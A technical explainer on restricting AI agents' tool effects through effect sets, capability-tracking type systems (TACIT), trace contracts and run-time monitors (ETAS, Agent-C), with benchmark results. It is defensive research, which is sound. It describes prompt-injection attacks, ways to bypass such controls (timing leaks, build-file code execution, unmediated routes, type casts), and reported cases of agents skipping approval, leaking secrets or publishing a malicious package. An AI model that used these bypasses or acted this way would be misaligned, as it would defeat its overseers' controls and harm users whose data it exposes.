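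A trace covers only the run that produced it. Huang and colleagues write E(*t*, *a*) for the set of effects of tool *t* with arguments *a* in a given deployment. An attacker can reach any effect in the union of these sets over all the arguments they can influence, but each test run reveals the set for only one choice of arguments. For instance, the triage agent's script from earlier would look harmless if none of the test issues contained the word "crash".

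Lamprou and colleagues checked Caruca's coverage against 666,468 commands from scripts on GitHub and found that it had tried only 10% of them exactly as written. The figure rises to 97.78% if one file path can stand in for another of the same kind, any number for any other, any text for any other, and a few arguments for many. Most of that increase comes from treating texts as interchangeable, which is reasonable for `echo` but not for `xargs`, whose text arguments name another command to run. Caruca also ignores environment variables, so it misses any behaviour that depends on them.

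Random arguments are unlikely to reveal much about MCP tools, so Huang and colleagues use targeted tests. Their system, MCP-FSD, uses a tool's description, schema, source code and launch settings to estimate which files the tool should be able to reach. It then plants a fake credential outside that set and tries to get the tool to return it. In one case, `git_add` accepted a file from outside the repository, and a second tool that displays pending changes then returned the contents. The researchers confirmed 150 such flaws in all. But a tool has to start before anyone can observe it. Of 7,222 local servers, the automated set-up started 86% of those in Python and 73% of those in JavaScript (Node.js), but only 12% of those in Rust, which are the easiest to analyse from source.

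*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested nine deliberately vulnerable servers with static analysis and with sandboxed execution, which used hostile inputs and monitored system calls. Sandboxed execution caught all nine. Static analysis caught both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it had no JavaScript parser. Even in Python, it only matched keywords and text patterns. The gap is therefore weak evidence for preferring observation to static analysis in general. Five of the JavaScript servers got the same sandbox risk score, 60.7, although they had different flaws, so the monitor may mostly have detected behaviour they shared. The audit included no harmless servers, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

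Observation is the best choice when a tool comes without source code but runs locally, or when its source is in a language that the company's analyser can't handle. It is also a good check on the other methods, because a single recorded effect can prove that a declaration or an analyser missed something.

### Combining the evidence

If the analysis is sound, the three sets fit inside one another:

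observed effects ⊆ actual effects ⊆ inferred effects

When the observed and inferred sets are equal, the company knows the tool's effects exactly. When they differ, the extra effects in the inferred set may be impossible or merely rare. Suppose the company examines the `write_file` tool with the hidden metrics, and runs its tests without a network connection:

| Evidence | Effects of `write_file` |
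| --- | --- |
| Author's description | `write-local` |
| Test runs | `write-local` |
| Source code | `write-local`, `send-out` |

The description and the tests agree, but both are wrong. The gate should keep `send-out` unless someone reads the code and rules it out. If a test instead reveals an effect that the analyser didn't list, the company should add it to the tool's effect set and also find the call or library entry missing from the analyser, because the same gap probably affects other tools.

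If an unresolved call leaves a tool with all five effects and nobody has time to study it, the company can restrict what the tool can do. For example, a sandbox that blocks all network traffic prevents the tool from sending data out directly, whatever its code contains, so the gate can remove `send-out` from its effect set. This works only if the tool is useful without a network.

Effect sets also go out of date. The company should store each one with the exact versions of the tool and its libraries. If any of these change, the company should give the tool all five effects again until someone repeats the check.

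## Type-checking the code an agent writes

Once every tool has an effect set, a gate can look up the effects of a single call. But many agents now write short programs that call several tools, with loops and conditions between the calls, and submit the whole program at once. This saves tokens, because intermediate results don't have to pass through the model. It also lets a compiler check every line before the program runs.

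A compiler accepts or rejects a whole program before any of it runs, whereas a gate that checks one call at a time may block the third call after the first two have already changed something. In an example from *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes Scala code to subtract 50 from a balance and return the new balance, but the code mistakenly returns text instead of a number. If the mistake were found only at run time, the balance would already have changed. The compiler catches it first, so the balance stays at 100, and the error message goes back to the model for another try.

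### Types with effects

An ordinary type checker works out what kind of value each expression produces, such as a number or a piece of text. An effect system also works out an effect set. Its results have the form

Γ ⊢ *e* : *T* ! *E*

This means that if the variables have the types listed in Γ, the expression *e* produces a value of type *T*, and running it has no effects outside the set *E*.

Calling a function may have effects even though defining it has none, so the checker stores the effects of the function's body in the function's type, as its *latent effect*. A function that takes an *A*, returns a *B* and has the latent effect *E* gets the type *A* →{*E*} *B*. *A Generic Approach to Flow-Sensitive Polymorphic Effects (Extended Version)* (2017) points out that the `throws` clause of a Java method states its latent effect, which is the set of exceptions that calling it may raise.

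Five rules cover most of a small language. *E*₁ is the effect set of *e*₁, and so on.

| Expression | Type | Effect set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a constant or a variable | the type it already has | empty |
| *e*₁ followed by *e*₂ | the type of *e*₂ | *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ |
| if *e*₁ then *e*₂ else *e*₃ | the type that *e*₂ and *e*₃ share | *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ ∪ *E*₃ |
| a function with a parameter of type *A* and a body *e*₁ of type *B* | *A* →{*E*₁} *B* | empty |
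| a call *e*₁(*e*₂), where *e*₁ has type *A* →{*E*} *B* | *B* | *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ ∪ *E* |

The last rule has three parts because a call evaluates the function and the argument, then runs the function's body, which releases the latent effect. Another rule lets the checker enlarge an effect set but never shrink it. A program can therefore pass a read-only function where reading and sending are both allowed, but it can't pass a function that sends where only reading is allowed. The sets don't record the order of effects. Some agent languages, such as *ETAS* (2026), also let programmers constrain that order.

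These rules are sound as long as the tools' types are right. If someone gives `ping` a type without `send-out`, the checker will miss that effect whenever a program calls `ping`. Once a function has a type, though, the checker never needs to look inside it again.

### Typing a five-line program by hand

Suppose the triage agent's tools have these types, which use the company's five effects:

```
read_issue   : Int →{read-untrusted} Text
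read_file    : Text →{read-private} Text
post_comment : (Int, Text) →{send-out} Unit
contains     : (Text, Text) →{} Bool
```

`Unit` is the result type of a function that has nothing to return. The agent submits this program, in which `() => ...` defines a function without parameters:

```
text  = read_issue(42)
notes = read_file("notes.md")
reply = () => post_comment(42, notes)
if contains(text, "crash") then
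    reply()
```

The checker goes through it line by line:

| Line | Type | Effect set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `text` is a `Text` | `read-untrusted` |
| 2 | `notes` is a `Text` | `read-private` |
| 3 | `reply` is a `() →{send-out} Unit` | empty |
| 4 | the condition is a `Bool` | empty |
| 5 | the call returns `Unit` | `send-out` |

Line 3 mentions `post_comment` but posts nothing, so its effect set is empty. The type of `reply` records the effect of `post_comment`, which is counted at line 5, where the program calls `reply`. The rule for `if` includes line 5's effects whether or not the issue mentions a crash, and the rule for sequences takes the union of all the sets. The whole program has the effects `read-untrusted`, `read-private` and `send-out`, a combination that the company's table rates as critical.

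Some of the call graphs in the last section missed calls like the one in line 5 because the program had stored the function as a value. Types don't have this gap. If the program put `reply` in a list, the type of the list's elements would still contain `send-out`.

As with single calls, though, the effect set doesn't reveal what the comment contains.

### Functions that take functions

Suppose the agent defines a function `twice`, which takes another function and calls it two times. The latent effect of `twice` depends on the function it receives. If its type allowed no effects, `twice` could accept only functions that have none, and if its type listed all five effects, running something harmless twice would count as critical.

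*Effect polymorphism* solves this by putting a variable in the type:

```
twice : (() →{e} Unit) →{e} Unit     for every effect set e
```

In `twice(reply)`, the checker sets *e* to `send-out`. If the agent passes a function that only reads an issue, *e* becomes `read-untrusted`. The same function appears in *Effect System*, the manual for AILANG, a small language intended for AI-written code. In AILANG, `twice` has a console effect when it prints and a file effect when it writes a file. The compiler rejects a function that declares only console output but reads a file.

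The drawback is extra notation that programmers have to read and maintain. *Let Functions Speak* (2026) notes that conventional effect systems put an effect variable in the signature of every function that takes another function as an argument.

### Capabilities instead of effect names

TACIT, the most thoroughly tested system of this kind for agents, uses a different notation. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "safety harness". TACIT is an MCP server that accepts Scala programs. The Scala compiler checks each program, and an interpreter runs those that pass. Programs can access files, commands and the network only through a small library. The operator has to switch off the agent's built-in tools for those things, or the agent can bypass TACIT.

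The library hands out *capabilities*, which are values that a program must hold in order to cause an effect. A file handle is one example. Scala 3 has an experimental feature called capture checking that records in a value's type which capabilities the value may use. This record is its *capture set*. If `f` is a file handle, a function that writes text to `f` has the type

```scala
String ->{f} Unit
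```

This resembles a latent effect, except that the braces contain a particular object instead of a kind of effect, so functions that write to different files have different types. The plain arrow in `String -> Unit` means that the function is *pure*, or uses no capabilities. The double arrow in `String => Unit` means that it may use any capability. Like an effect set, a capture set is an upper bound.

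Capabilities also remove the need for an effect variable in `twice`. Its parameter can have the type `() => Unit`, because code that calls `twice(f)` must already have access to `f`, and the compiler attributes that use to the calling code.

Odersky and colleagues require three properties of any language used in this way. *Capability safety* means a program can't forge a capability or hide that it uses one. *Capability completeness* means every effect relevant to safety needs a capability, except effects that the system can contain at run time. If a program could print without a capability, an empty capture set would not prove that the program keeps a secret. *Local purity* means the types can require one part of a program to use no capabilities while the rest reads and writes freely.

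### Wrapping private data

Local purity lets TACIT distinguish a thank-you comment from a leak. When a program reads a file the operator has marked as private, the library returns the text inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can't unwrap the text. It can only pass a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the text and wraps the result again.

The compiler accepts this program, which measures the length of a private file:

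```scala
requestFileSystem("/srv/private") {
  val notes = readClassified("notes.md")
  val length = notes.map(text => text.length)
  println(length)
}
```

Computing a length uses no capabilities, so `map` accepts the function. The last line prints the wrapper, not the number, so the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. The user sees the real number through a separate channel that the model can't read.

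The compiler rejects this one:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/srv/private") {
  val notes = readClassified("notes.md")
  notes.map(text => println(text))
}
```

Printing needs a capability, here called `io`, so the function passed to `map` has the type `String ->{io} Unit`. But `map` requires a function with an empty capture set. Odersky and colleagues recorded the same error in their experiments when an agent tried to print a GitHub key. If the company added `post_comment` to the library as a function that needs a capability, the compiler would stop the private file from reaching a comment in the same way.

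TACIT is more precise than the running set of read effects, which classifies every later comment as critical. Under TACIT, the agent can open the file and then post "Thanks, we can reproduce this", because the file's text never reached the model and so the model cannot leak it.

The triage agent, however, reads private source code to find the cause of a bug. If the company marks the whole repository as private, the main model can't read the code. The program can pass wrapped text to a separate trusted model, whose answer stays wrapped, but then that model has to find the bug. If the company marks only the credentials as private, the main model can do its job, but the compiler won't stop it from publishing the README. *Safe Scala an introduction*, by VirtusLab, a software consultancy that works with Scala, makes the general point that an agent loses much of its usefulness when operators classify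 too much.

### Scopes and safe mode

In both programs, `requestFileSystem` creates a capability for one folder, passes it to the code in braces, and withdraws it when that code ends. If a program tries to keep its access by returning a function that reads a file later, the compiler rejects it, because the function's type would have to name the folder's capability, which code outside the braces can't do. Opening a folder also requires `io`, so an agent can't open one inside `map` and write a secret to it. `requestNetwork` and `requestExecPermission` work the same way for web hosts and shell commands.

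All this depends on the compiler never losing track of a capability. Ordinary Scala contains features that would let a program cheat. A *type cast*, for example, tells the compiler to treat a value as having another type, so a program could cast `String ->{io} Unit` to `String -> Unit` and pass it to `map`. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted version of the language for agents' code. It forbids:

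- type casts and pattern matches that the compiler can't check
- annotations that switch off checks
- a module of deliberately unsafe features
- reflection, which means looking up and running code by name at run time

An agent's program can use a global library object only if the object was compiled in safe mode or marked `@assumeSafe`. The mark is a human author's promise that the object is safe. The compiler doesn't verify this promise, and the agent's own code can't use the mark. It is useful for building controlled exits, such as a mail function that asks the user before sending anything.

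Safe mode does allow exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, even though a program could hide a secret in one. Exceptions such as division by zero are too common for a type system to track in practice. TACIT instead catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap.

### Does the type system stop leaks?

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including API keys and confidential documents. They wrote 12 legitimate tasks, such as summarising a confidential incident report, and combined each with 10 prompt injections. Another 11 trials had no injection; the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. For each model, they ran all 131 trials both with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and with the secrets as plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared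 in the agent's output.

| Model | Secrets | Secure trials (of 131) | Legitimate tasks completed (of 120) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | wrapped | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | plain text | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | wrapped | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | plain text | 91.6% | 88.3% |

With plain text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 120 injections but leaked secrets in response to two of the 11 malicious requests. MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in three of the injection trials and in response to eight of the malicious requests.

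The perfect scores are expected from the design, since the trials measured exactly the property that the compiler enforces. They are good evidence that the implementation works against attacks on the model, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who looks for bugs in the compiler or the library. Most of the injections tried to persuade the model, for example by passing off the secrets as test data, though some supplied ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files.

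Wrapping the secrets did not reduce the number of completed tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed far more tasks when they were wrapped, but Odersky and colleagues suspect this is an artefact of their set-up. In the plain-text trials, the model often ran out of turns or time, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

They also ported the AgentDojo benchmark, including its planted injections, and ran it with gemini-2.5-pro and o4-mini-high. AgentDojo counted one successful attack in about 1,900 trials. The user had asked the agent to book a specific hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one in the reviews. The agent booked the requested hotel but quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the answer contained the other hotel's name.

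In this port, tools that read emails, files or web pages returned wrapped text, so the main model never read most of the hostile instructions. However, the port seems to have relaxed the purity rule. The published signature of the function for sending money lists no capability, and the agents' instructions discuss side effects inside `map`. A loophole of this kind is hard to avoid when an agent must pay a bill whose amount appears only in a protected file. The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of hiding hostile text from the model than about the effect of the type check.

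Hiding text can also reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's completion rates comparable to those of CaMeL, a rival design that tracks labels on data at run time. The comparison was mixed with gemini-2.5-pro, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four of AgentDojo's domains. In the office domain, TACIT completed 52.9% of tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4%.

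### Can agents write code that passes?

Models' training data contains little Scala with capture checking, so the compiler might reject much of the code they write. To test this, Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on two other benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates conversations with customers of an airline and a shop, and SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real software issues to fix.

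| Model | Method | Airline | Retail | SWE-bench Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | tool calls | 43.8% | 53.3% | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | TACIT | 45.2% | 57.0% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2.5 | tool calls | 58.4% | 75.1% | 43.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | TACIT | 61.0% | 77.5% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | tool calls | 57.8% | 74.6% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | TACIT | 58.6% | 75.5% | not tested |

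On τ²-bench, TACIT scored higher in every comparison, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to the clearer structure of typed results and to the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, TACIT solved five fewer issues. Between 0.32% and 7.93% of the τ²-bench programs needed a retry, depending on the model and domain, and these usually passed after one or two. Typical mistakes were simple ones, such as forgetting that a dollar sign has a special meaning in Scala text.

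These figures mostly measure how well models write typed Scala. The published signatures of the airline and retail functions name no capabilities, so the agents rarely had to manage any. SWE-bench Lite is the more relevant test because the agents requested access to files and commands, but it covers only one model.

Later results from the same group are less favourable. In LACUNA, a model's program can call a model again, and the compiler checks the code that each call returns. With the newer deepseek-v4-flash, LACUNA solved 76.0% of τ²-bench tasks across four domains, against 90.0% for ordinary tool calls, though Zhao and colleagues describe the two as on par. The compiler rejected 22.4% of that model's programs for the retail tasks. For the weaker gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it rejected between 3.2% of programs in retail and 89% in telecoms. The type checks may not explain the whole gap, because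 LACUNA differs from TACIT in other ways too, but we can't conclude from TACIT's scores that typed code generally performs as well as ordinary tool calls.

Stronger models have been released since the ones in these tests. They probably write better Scala and are harder to deceive, so type checks would hinder them less and prevent fewer leaks. Compile time hardly matters, because the compiler checks a typical program in under a second. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that capture checking takes less than 15% of total compilation time.

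### Where the types stop

A program's type shows that it uses a folder, but not which one. While the program runs, the library checks each path and raises an error if it is outside the permitted folder. It checks hosts and commands against lists in the same way. A gate that needs the path before the program runs has to find it in the program text, which works only if the agent wrote the path as a constant.

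TACIT also doesn't rate programs by risk. A gate could derive a program's effects from the capabilities it requests. A program that requests neither network access nor shell commands would then not get the `send-out` effect for sending data over the network. But TACIT's file capability covers reading, writing and deleting, so the company would have to split it into three before a gate could rate deleting as riskier than reading.

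The types don't cover shell commands, because the compiler checks only the Scala code that starts them. Odersky and colleagues recommend a sandbox and a short list of safe commands, such as Scala's build tool `sbt`. But `sbt` runs code from a project's build files, so an agent that can edit those files and start `sbt` can run any code the sandbox allows.

A program can also leak information through timing. A function passed to `map` could run for a second if the first bit of a key is 1 and finish immediately if it is 0. The function is pure, so the compiler accepts it, and the agent learns the bit by measuring how long the call took.

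Everything also depends on the trusted library, which is about 1,000 lines long, and on the functions that a company adds. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's documentation from October 2026, describes a newer function that sends wrapped text to any host on the operator's list. If the company put GitHub's API on the list so that the agent could comment on issues, a program might use this function to publish a private file as a comment. The documentation also warns that `Classified` protects secrets from disclosure but not from tampering. Unless the operator forbids it, an agent can overwrite a private file that controls who may log in to the machine.

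The compiler's part is not complete either. According to its project page, lampepfl's *TACIT* enforced the safe-mode rules in March 2026 with a validator that searched programs for forbidden patterns, so it could catch only the patterns on its list. By October, TACIT could also switch on the compiler's own safe mode, which is still experimental. Computer-checked proofs have shown that the core of capture checking is sound, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs its own soundness argument.

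A company whose agents write Python can't simply adopt the same checks, because Python has no compiler that tracks capabilities. Odersky and colleagues consider Scala 3 the only production-ready language that tracks them. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) compares other designs. Bastion checks agents' programs in F\*, a language built for formal proofs. CapScope fixes an agent's capabilities before the agent reads any untrusted text, then checks them at each call.

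Finally, a program can misuse a capability that it legitimately holds. When Zhao and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks against LACUNA, eight of about 1,900 succeeded. Each agent had only the capabilities its task required, but the compiler does not stop an attacker who steers the model into misusing one of them.

### Is this too strict for current models?

TACIT treats the model as an attacker. Someone might object that this is excessive now that leading models resist most injections on their own. The experiments partly support this objection, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 120 injections without the type system.

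Odersky and colleagues reply that injections still work in practice. They cite the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who extracted users' data through Anthropic's Files API, and the company Check Point, which silently ran commands through malicious settings in a code repository. They also expect businesses to run hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision. They argue that at that scale, simple mistakes are very likely to cause serious vulnerabilities even if nobody attacks.

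The paper's data also supports the strict treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up secrets only when the user's request was deceptive, and resistance to injections does not prevent that. An agent can often use credentials without reading them, so treating them strictly does little to limit its work, and their secrecy no longer depends on the model's judgement. The strict treatment is much harder to justify for source code that the agent has to understand.

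## Checking the order of effects in a workflow

Effect sets don't record the order in which effects happen. Suppose the company lets its triage agent fix bugs as well as report them, provided an engineer approves each patch before the agent writes it to the repository. A program that asks for approval and then writes the patch has the same effect set as one that writes the patch first. The second program breaks the company's rule, but a gate that checks only the effect set must treat both programs the same way.

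Agents do break such rules. *ETAS* cites a bug in the coding agent Goose, where a user's session required approval for sensitive tools, but a sub-agent started in automatic mode and ran them without asking. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer-service agent disclosed an order's details before checking who the customer was, even though a guardrail model was monitoring it.

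Effect systems can be extended to track the order of effects. In *Types and trace effects of higher order programs*, Skalka, Smith and Van Horn (2008) showed how to infer an upper bound on the sequences of events a program can produce and check those sequences against a rule. The programming language ETAS applies this idea to agents.

### Declaring the workflow

In most agent frameworks, agents and tools are ordinary objects connected by callbacks, so a compiler can't see which operations a workflow may perform. ETAS has a separate kind of declaration for each part:

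- An `action` is an operation outside the program, such as asking for approval or writing to a repository.
- A `tool` makes operations available to a model.
- An `agent` combines a model with a list of permitted tools and a type for its answer.
- A `flow` is ordinary typed code that connects the other parts.
- A `spec` is a rule for the compiler to check.

The company's rule and the code that applies a patch could look like this:

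```
spec AskFirst = Approval.ask >> Repo.write;

flow fix(p: Patch) -> unit
    ![Approval.ask, Repo.write] ~ AskFirst {
  if perform Approval.ask(p) {
    perform Repo.write(p);
  }
}
```

The `>>` means any write needs an earlier request for approval, and `~` attaches this rule to the flow. The square brackets list the operations that may reach the flow's caller. Each `perform` requests an operation. The model that proposes the patch runs in a separate agent, and ETAS generates code that checks each tool call the model proposes against that agent's list.

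### Escaping effects and request summaries

Developers often want to try out a workflow without changing anything. In ETAS, they can use a *handler*, which intercepts an operation and supplies a result in place of the host (the software that carries out real operations).

```
let DryRun = handler { Repo.write(p) => { resume; } };
```

If a program runs `fix(p) with DryRun`, the handler catches the write and `resume` continues as if it had succeeded. The repository stays unchanged.

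Effect systems with handlers normally drop an intercepted operation from the program's type, since it no longer reaches the outside. ETAS does this too, but also keeps a second record. Its typing results have the form

Γ ⊢ *e* : *T* ! ε ▷ *A*

Here ε is the set of *escaping effects*, the operations that may leave *e* without a handler catching them. *A* is the *request summary*, an upper bound on the sequences of operations that *e* may request, whether or not a handler catches them.

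| Expression | Escaping effects | Request summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a request for operation *op* | {*op*} | *op* |
| *e*₁ followed by *e*₂ | ε₁ ∪ ε₂ | *A*₁ ; *A*₂ |
| a choice between *e*₁ and *e*₂ | ε₁ ∪ ε₂ | *A*₁ ⊔ *A*₂ |
| *e* run under a handler | (ε \ *H*) ∪ ε_h | pref(*A* ∥ *A*_h\*) |

`fix` asks, then either stops or writes. Its summary is *a* ; (1 ⊔ *w*), where *a* stands for asking, *w* for writing and 1 for no request. The semicolon means "then" and ⊔ means "or".

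In the handler rule, *H* is the set of operations the handler catches, and ε_h and *A*_h describe what the handler's own code does. The rule removes *H* from the escaping effects and adds ε_h, but it removes nothing from the summary. The handler's code may run any number of times, which gives *A*_h\*, and its requests may fall anywhere among those of *e*, so ∥ interleaves the two in every possible way. A handler can also end the block early, so `pref` adds every prefix of each sequence. `DryRun` makes no requests of its own, so `fix` run under it may request nothing, *a*, or *a* followed by *w*.

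Suppose the agent that proposes patches is only allowed to read, and someone adds a write to its code, wrapped in `DryRun`. The agent's escaping effects still contain only reads. If the summary also left out the write, no check would find it.

The check should count intercepted writes, even if they do no harm, because developers use a dry run to learn how the live workflow will behave. A check that ignored these writes couldn't show whether the live version obeys the rule. People can also be wrong about whether a simulation is in place. *ETAS* cites an Anthropic security evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 was told in its instructions that it was working offline. A configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package to the public Python package index.

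### Trace contracts

A *trace contract* is the set of request sequences that a rule permits. ETAS requires each contract to be a *regular language*, which means that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise the permitted sequences. `AskFirst` becomes

*P* = 1 ⊔ *a* ; (*a* ⊔ *w*)\*

A permitted sequence is either empty or starts with a request for approval, followed by any mixture of asking and writing. The compiler then tests whether

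Pref(L(*A*)) ⊆ L(*P*)

L(*A*) and L(*P*) are the sets of sequences that *A* and *P* describe, and Pref adds all prefixes of those sequences. Prefixes matter because a program may crash or never finish, and the writes it has already made remain.

A contract that permits a sequence must also permit every beginning of that sequence, which limits the rules it can express. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that this limit applies to any monitor that can only watch a program and stop it. For example, no such monitor can enforce the rule that a seller must deliver after a customer pays, because the seller might always deliver later. It can only stop a paid seller from doing anything else before delivering. Similarly, `AskFirst` can forbid an unapproved write, but no trace contract can require the agent to apply a patch that an engineer has approved.

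### Proved, rejected or monitored

The compiler turns the contract into an *automaton*, a machine that is always in one of a few states and may change state at each request. Each state corresponds to a set of continuations still permitted. At the start, that set is *P*. After a request for approval, any mixture of approval requests and writes may follow. If the first request is a write, no continuation is permitted.

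| Current state | After `Approval.ask` | After `Repo.write` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | asked | bad |
| asked | asked | asked |
| bad | bad | bad |

The running set of read effects that a gate keeps during a session works in a similar way.

To check a workflow, the compiler runs the automaton on the whole summary and collects every state where a complete sequence can end. For a loop, it repeats this until no new states appear. The automaton can't leave the bad state, so a sequence that ends in another state never broke the rule.

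| Workflow | Summary | Possible final states | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| asks, then may write | *a* ; (1 ⊔ *w*) | asked | proved |
| writes, then asks | *w* ; *a* | bad | rejected |
| does either, depending on input | (*a* ; *w*) ⊔ (*w* ; *a*) | asked, bad | admitted with a residual monitor |
| lets a model choose freely | (*a* ⊔ *w*)\* | start, asked, bad | admitted with a residual monitor |

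The last row describes a typical agent loop, in which the model has both tools and picks one at each step. Because the model chooses the order at run time, no compiler can prove it in advance, though proof is possible where ordinary code sets the order, as in `fix`.

The formal rule rejects a workflow only if every possible sequence breaks the contract, which makes it lenient towards handlers. If a read-only flow always requests a write under `DryRun`, its summary contains both *w* and the empty sequence, because `pref` adds the beginnings of each sequence. The contract permits the empty sequence, so the formal rule would admit the flow with a monitor. The actual compiler is stricter and rejects the flow, because it detects that the write is certain.

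A *residual monitor* is a run-time check for what the compiler could not prove. In ETAS, the monitor is the same automaton, applied to the requests the program actually makes. If the next request would lead to the bad state, the monitor halts the program before a handler or the host acts on it. If the compiler has proved the contract, the compiler can leave the monitor out.

ETAS keeps the whole automaton if any doubt remains. *Control-Flow Residual Analysis for Symbolic Automata* (Azzopardi, Colombo and Pace, 2017) describes ways to keep less of it, such as dropping events that never change the state. In its study of a financial transaction system, monitoring added 97% to the running time on average, and the analyses reduced this to as little as 4%. Agents gain less speed from this, because checking a tool call takes far less time than waiting for a model's reply. For them, the main benefit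 of a proof is that the contract can't halt the workflow halfway.

### Approval requested, approval given

`AskFirst` requires only that the agent asked. Suppose a developer removes the `if` from `fix`:

```
perform Approval.ask(p);
perform Repo.write(p);
```

This code writes the patch even if the engineer refuses. Its summary is *a* ; *w*, so the compiler proves that it obeys the contract. One request for approval also covers every later write, even of a different patch, because the automaton stays in the "asked" state. The compiler misses both problems because summaries contain only the names of operations, and the engineer's reply and the actual patch exist only at run time.

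ETAS relies on two other checks for these. The `if` tests the reply, and before a real write, the host tests a condition called a *grant*. The grant can depend on the actual arguments and everything that has happened in the run, so it can require consent to this particular patch. The contract doesn't require the programmer to write the `if`, and the compiler can't verify the grant in advance, so a company has to review both separately.

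Other designs include more in the rule itself. Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C checks rules at run time and can use a tool's arguments, output and stored data. Its rule for the customer-service agent requires that an earlier identity lookup succeeded and returned the owner of the requested order. *Concordat* (2026) makes a human decision a protocol step that only a person can take. *MENTOR* (2026) uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, for rules about order, and separate constraints for arguments.

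A compiler could also track patches separately by giving each object its own automaton, a technique Azzopardi and colleagues describe. Approving one patch would then not permit the agent to write another. But the compiler has to determine whether the approved patch and the written patch are the same object. This is easy in `fix`, where both are `p`, but harder if the program keeps several patches in a list. When the compiler can't determine this, it has to account for both possibilities, so more programs need a monitor.

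### What the soundness theorems assume

*ETAS* proves two results about well-typed programs that hold whatever the model returns. The requests in every run obey the contract, with a monitor where necessary, and every operation the host carries out is among the escaping effects. As with ordinary effect types, the theorems assume that each operation's signature is correct and that the host's operations have no unreported effects.

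They also assume *complete mediation*, which means every action with an effect has to pass through the check. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, and that a rule about sending works only if its author has found them all. The triage agent's `run_command` tool causes this problem for `AskFirst`, because `git push` can change the repository without requesting `Repo.write`. The contract would have to treat such commands as writes too.

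*CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a design that requires a signed permit for each protected action. In a test where one direct route bypassed the check, the action went ahead even though every check on the normal route still worked.

Developers can test for complete mediation by listing the routes. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts a gate in an operating system's kernel, counted 59 routes from the agent to the system in July 2026, and 43 of them went through the gate. Of the other 16, ten reached nothing that needed a check, but six, including routes for fetching data and sending messages, could reach resources. The author withdrew an earlier claim that all of 123 routes were covered.

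*Kairos* (2026) places its monitor where all data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment, so it doesn't rely on the agent's declared actions. The monitor observes every event, whichever interface the agent uses. But it can only estimate where the data came from, and it has no information about what the agent was meant to do, so it may block legitimate work or let attacks through.

### How much testing ETAS has had

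The safety evaluation in *ETAS* is small. The paper presents Nomo, a coding agent written in 7,671 lines of ETAS code, and tests the part that decides which files to read or search. The ten test scenarios used scripted model replies and tool results. Four finished normally and six stopped where they should have. Handlers caught all 19 requests, and the recorded sequences matched the expected ones.

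The developers also gave the compiler six short test programs. It accepted the one that asked before writing, and the same program under a dry run. It rejected the four altered versions:

- one with no request for approval
- one that asked only after writing
- one with a forbidden write hidden behind a handler
- one with a write missing from its declared escaping effects

None of the six mixed permitted and forbidden orders, so they didn't test the compiler on the case that needs a residual monitor.

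A separate model of the monitor, written in Python, did cover that case. It also compared 384 contracts with a direct reading of their rules on every sequence of up to six requests drawn from three operations, and all 419,712 comparisons agreed. This is good evidence that the automaton is constructed correctly, but not that the compiler computes the right summary for a large program. The safety tests involved no live model or attacker, and they don't show how often a realistic workflow would end up with a monitor instead of a proof.

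### Workflows in existing frameworks

A company can check some rules about the order of effects without rewriting its agents in ETAS. Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI describe a workflow as a graph of steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically and checks a rule by exploring every combination of a step in the graph and a state of the rule's automaton. To check that a person always reviews a sensitive tool call, *Agentproof* deletes the human-review steps from the graph and looks for a remaining path to the tool. If it finds one, the agent can reach the tool without review. Checking takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps.

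Xavier and colleagues found that 55% of the 18 workflows they tested lacked required human review, but they had written the workflows themselves, so the figure isn't an estimate of how common the problem is in practice. Any such check also depends on an accurate graph of the workflow. Agentproof infers the types of some steps partly from their names, so it might count a step called "human review" as human review even if no person is involved. If the workflow changes while it is running, someone has to check the new graph.

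A workflow graph helps little if the model may call any tool at any time, so an order rule for such an agent needs a run-time check. Agent-C does this check and, when it detects a forbidden call, has the model generate another. Kamath and colleagues tested it on simulated airline and shop conversations from τ-bench.

| Model | Method | Followed the rules | Completed the task within the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
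| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no guardrail | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | no guardrail | 83.7% | 66.1% |
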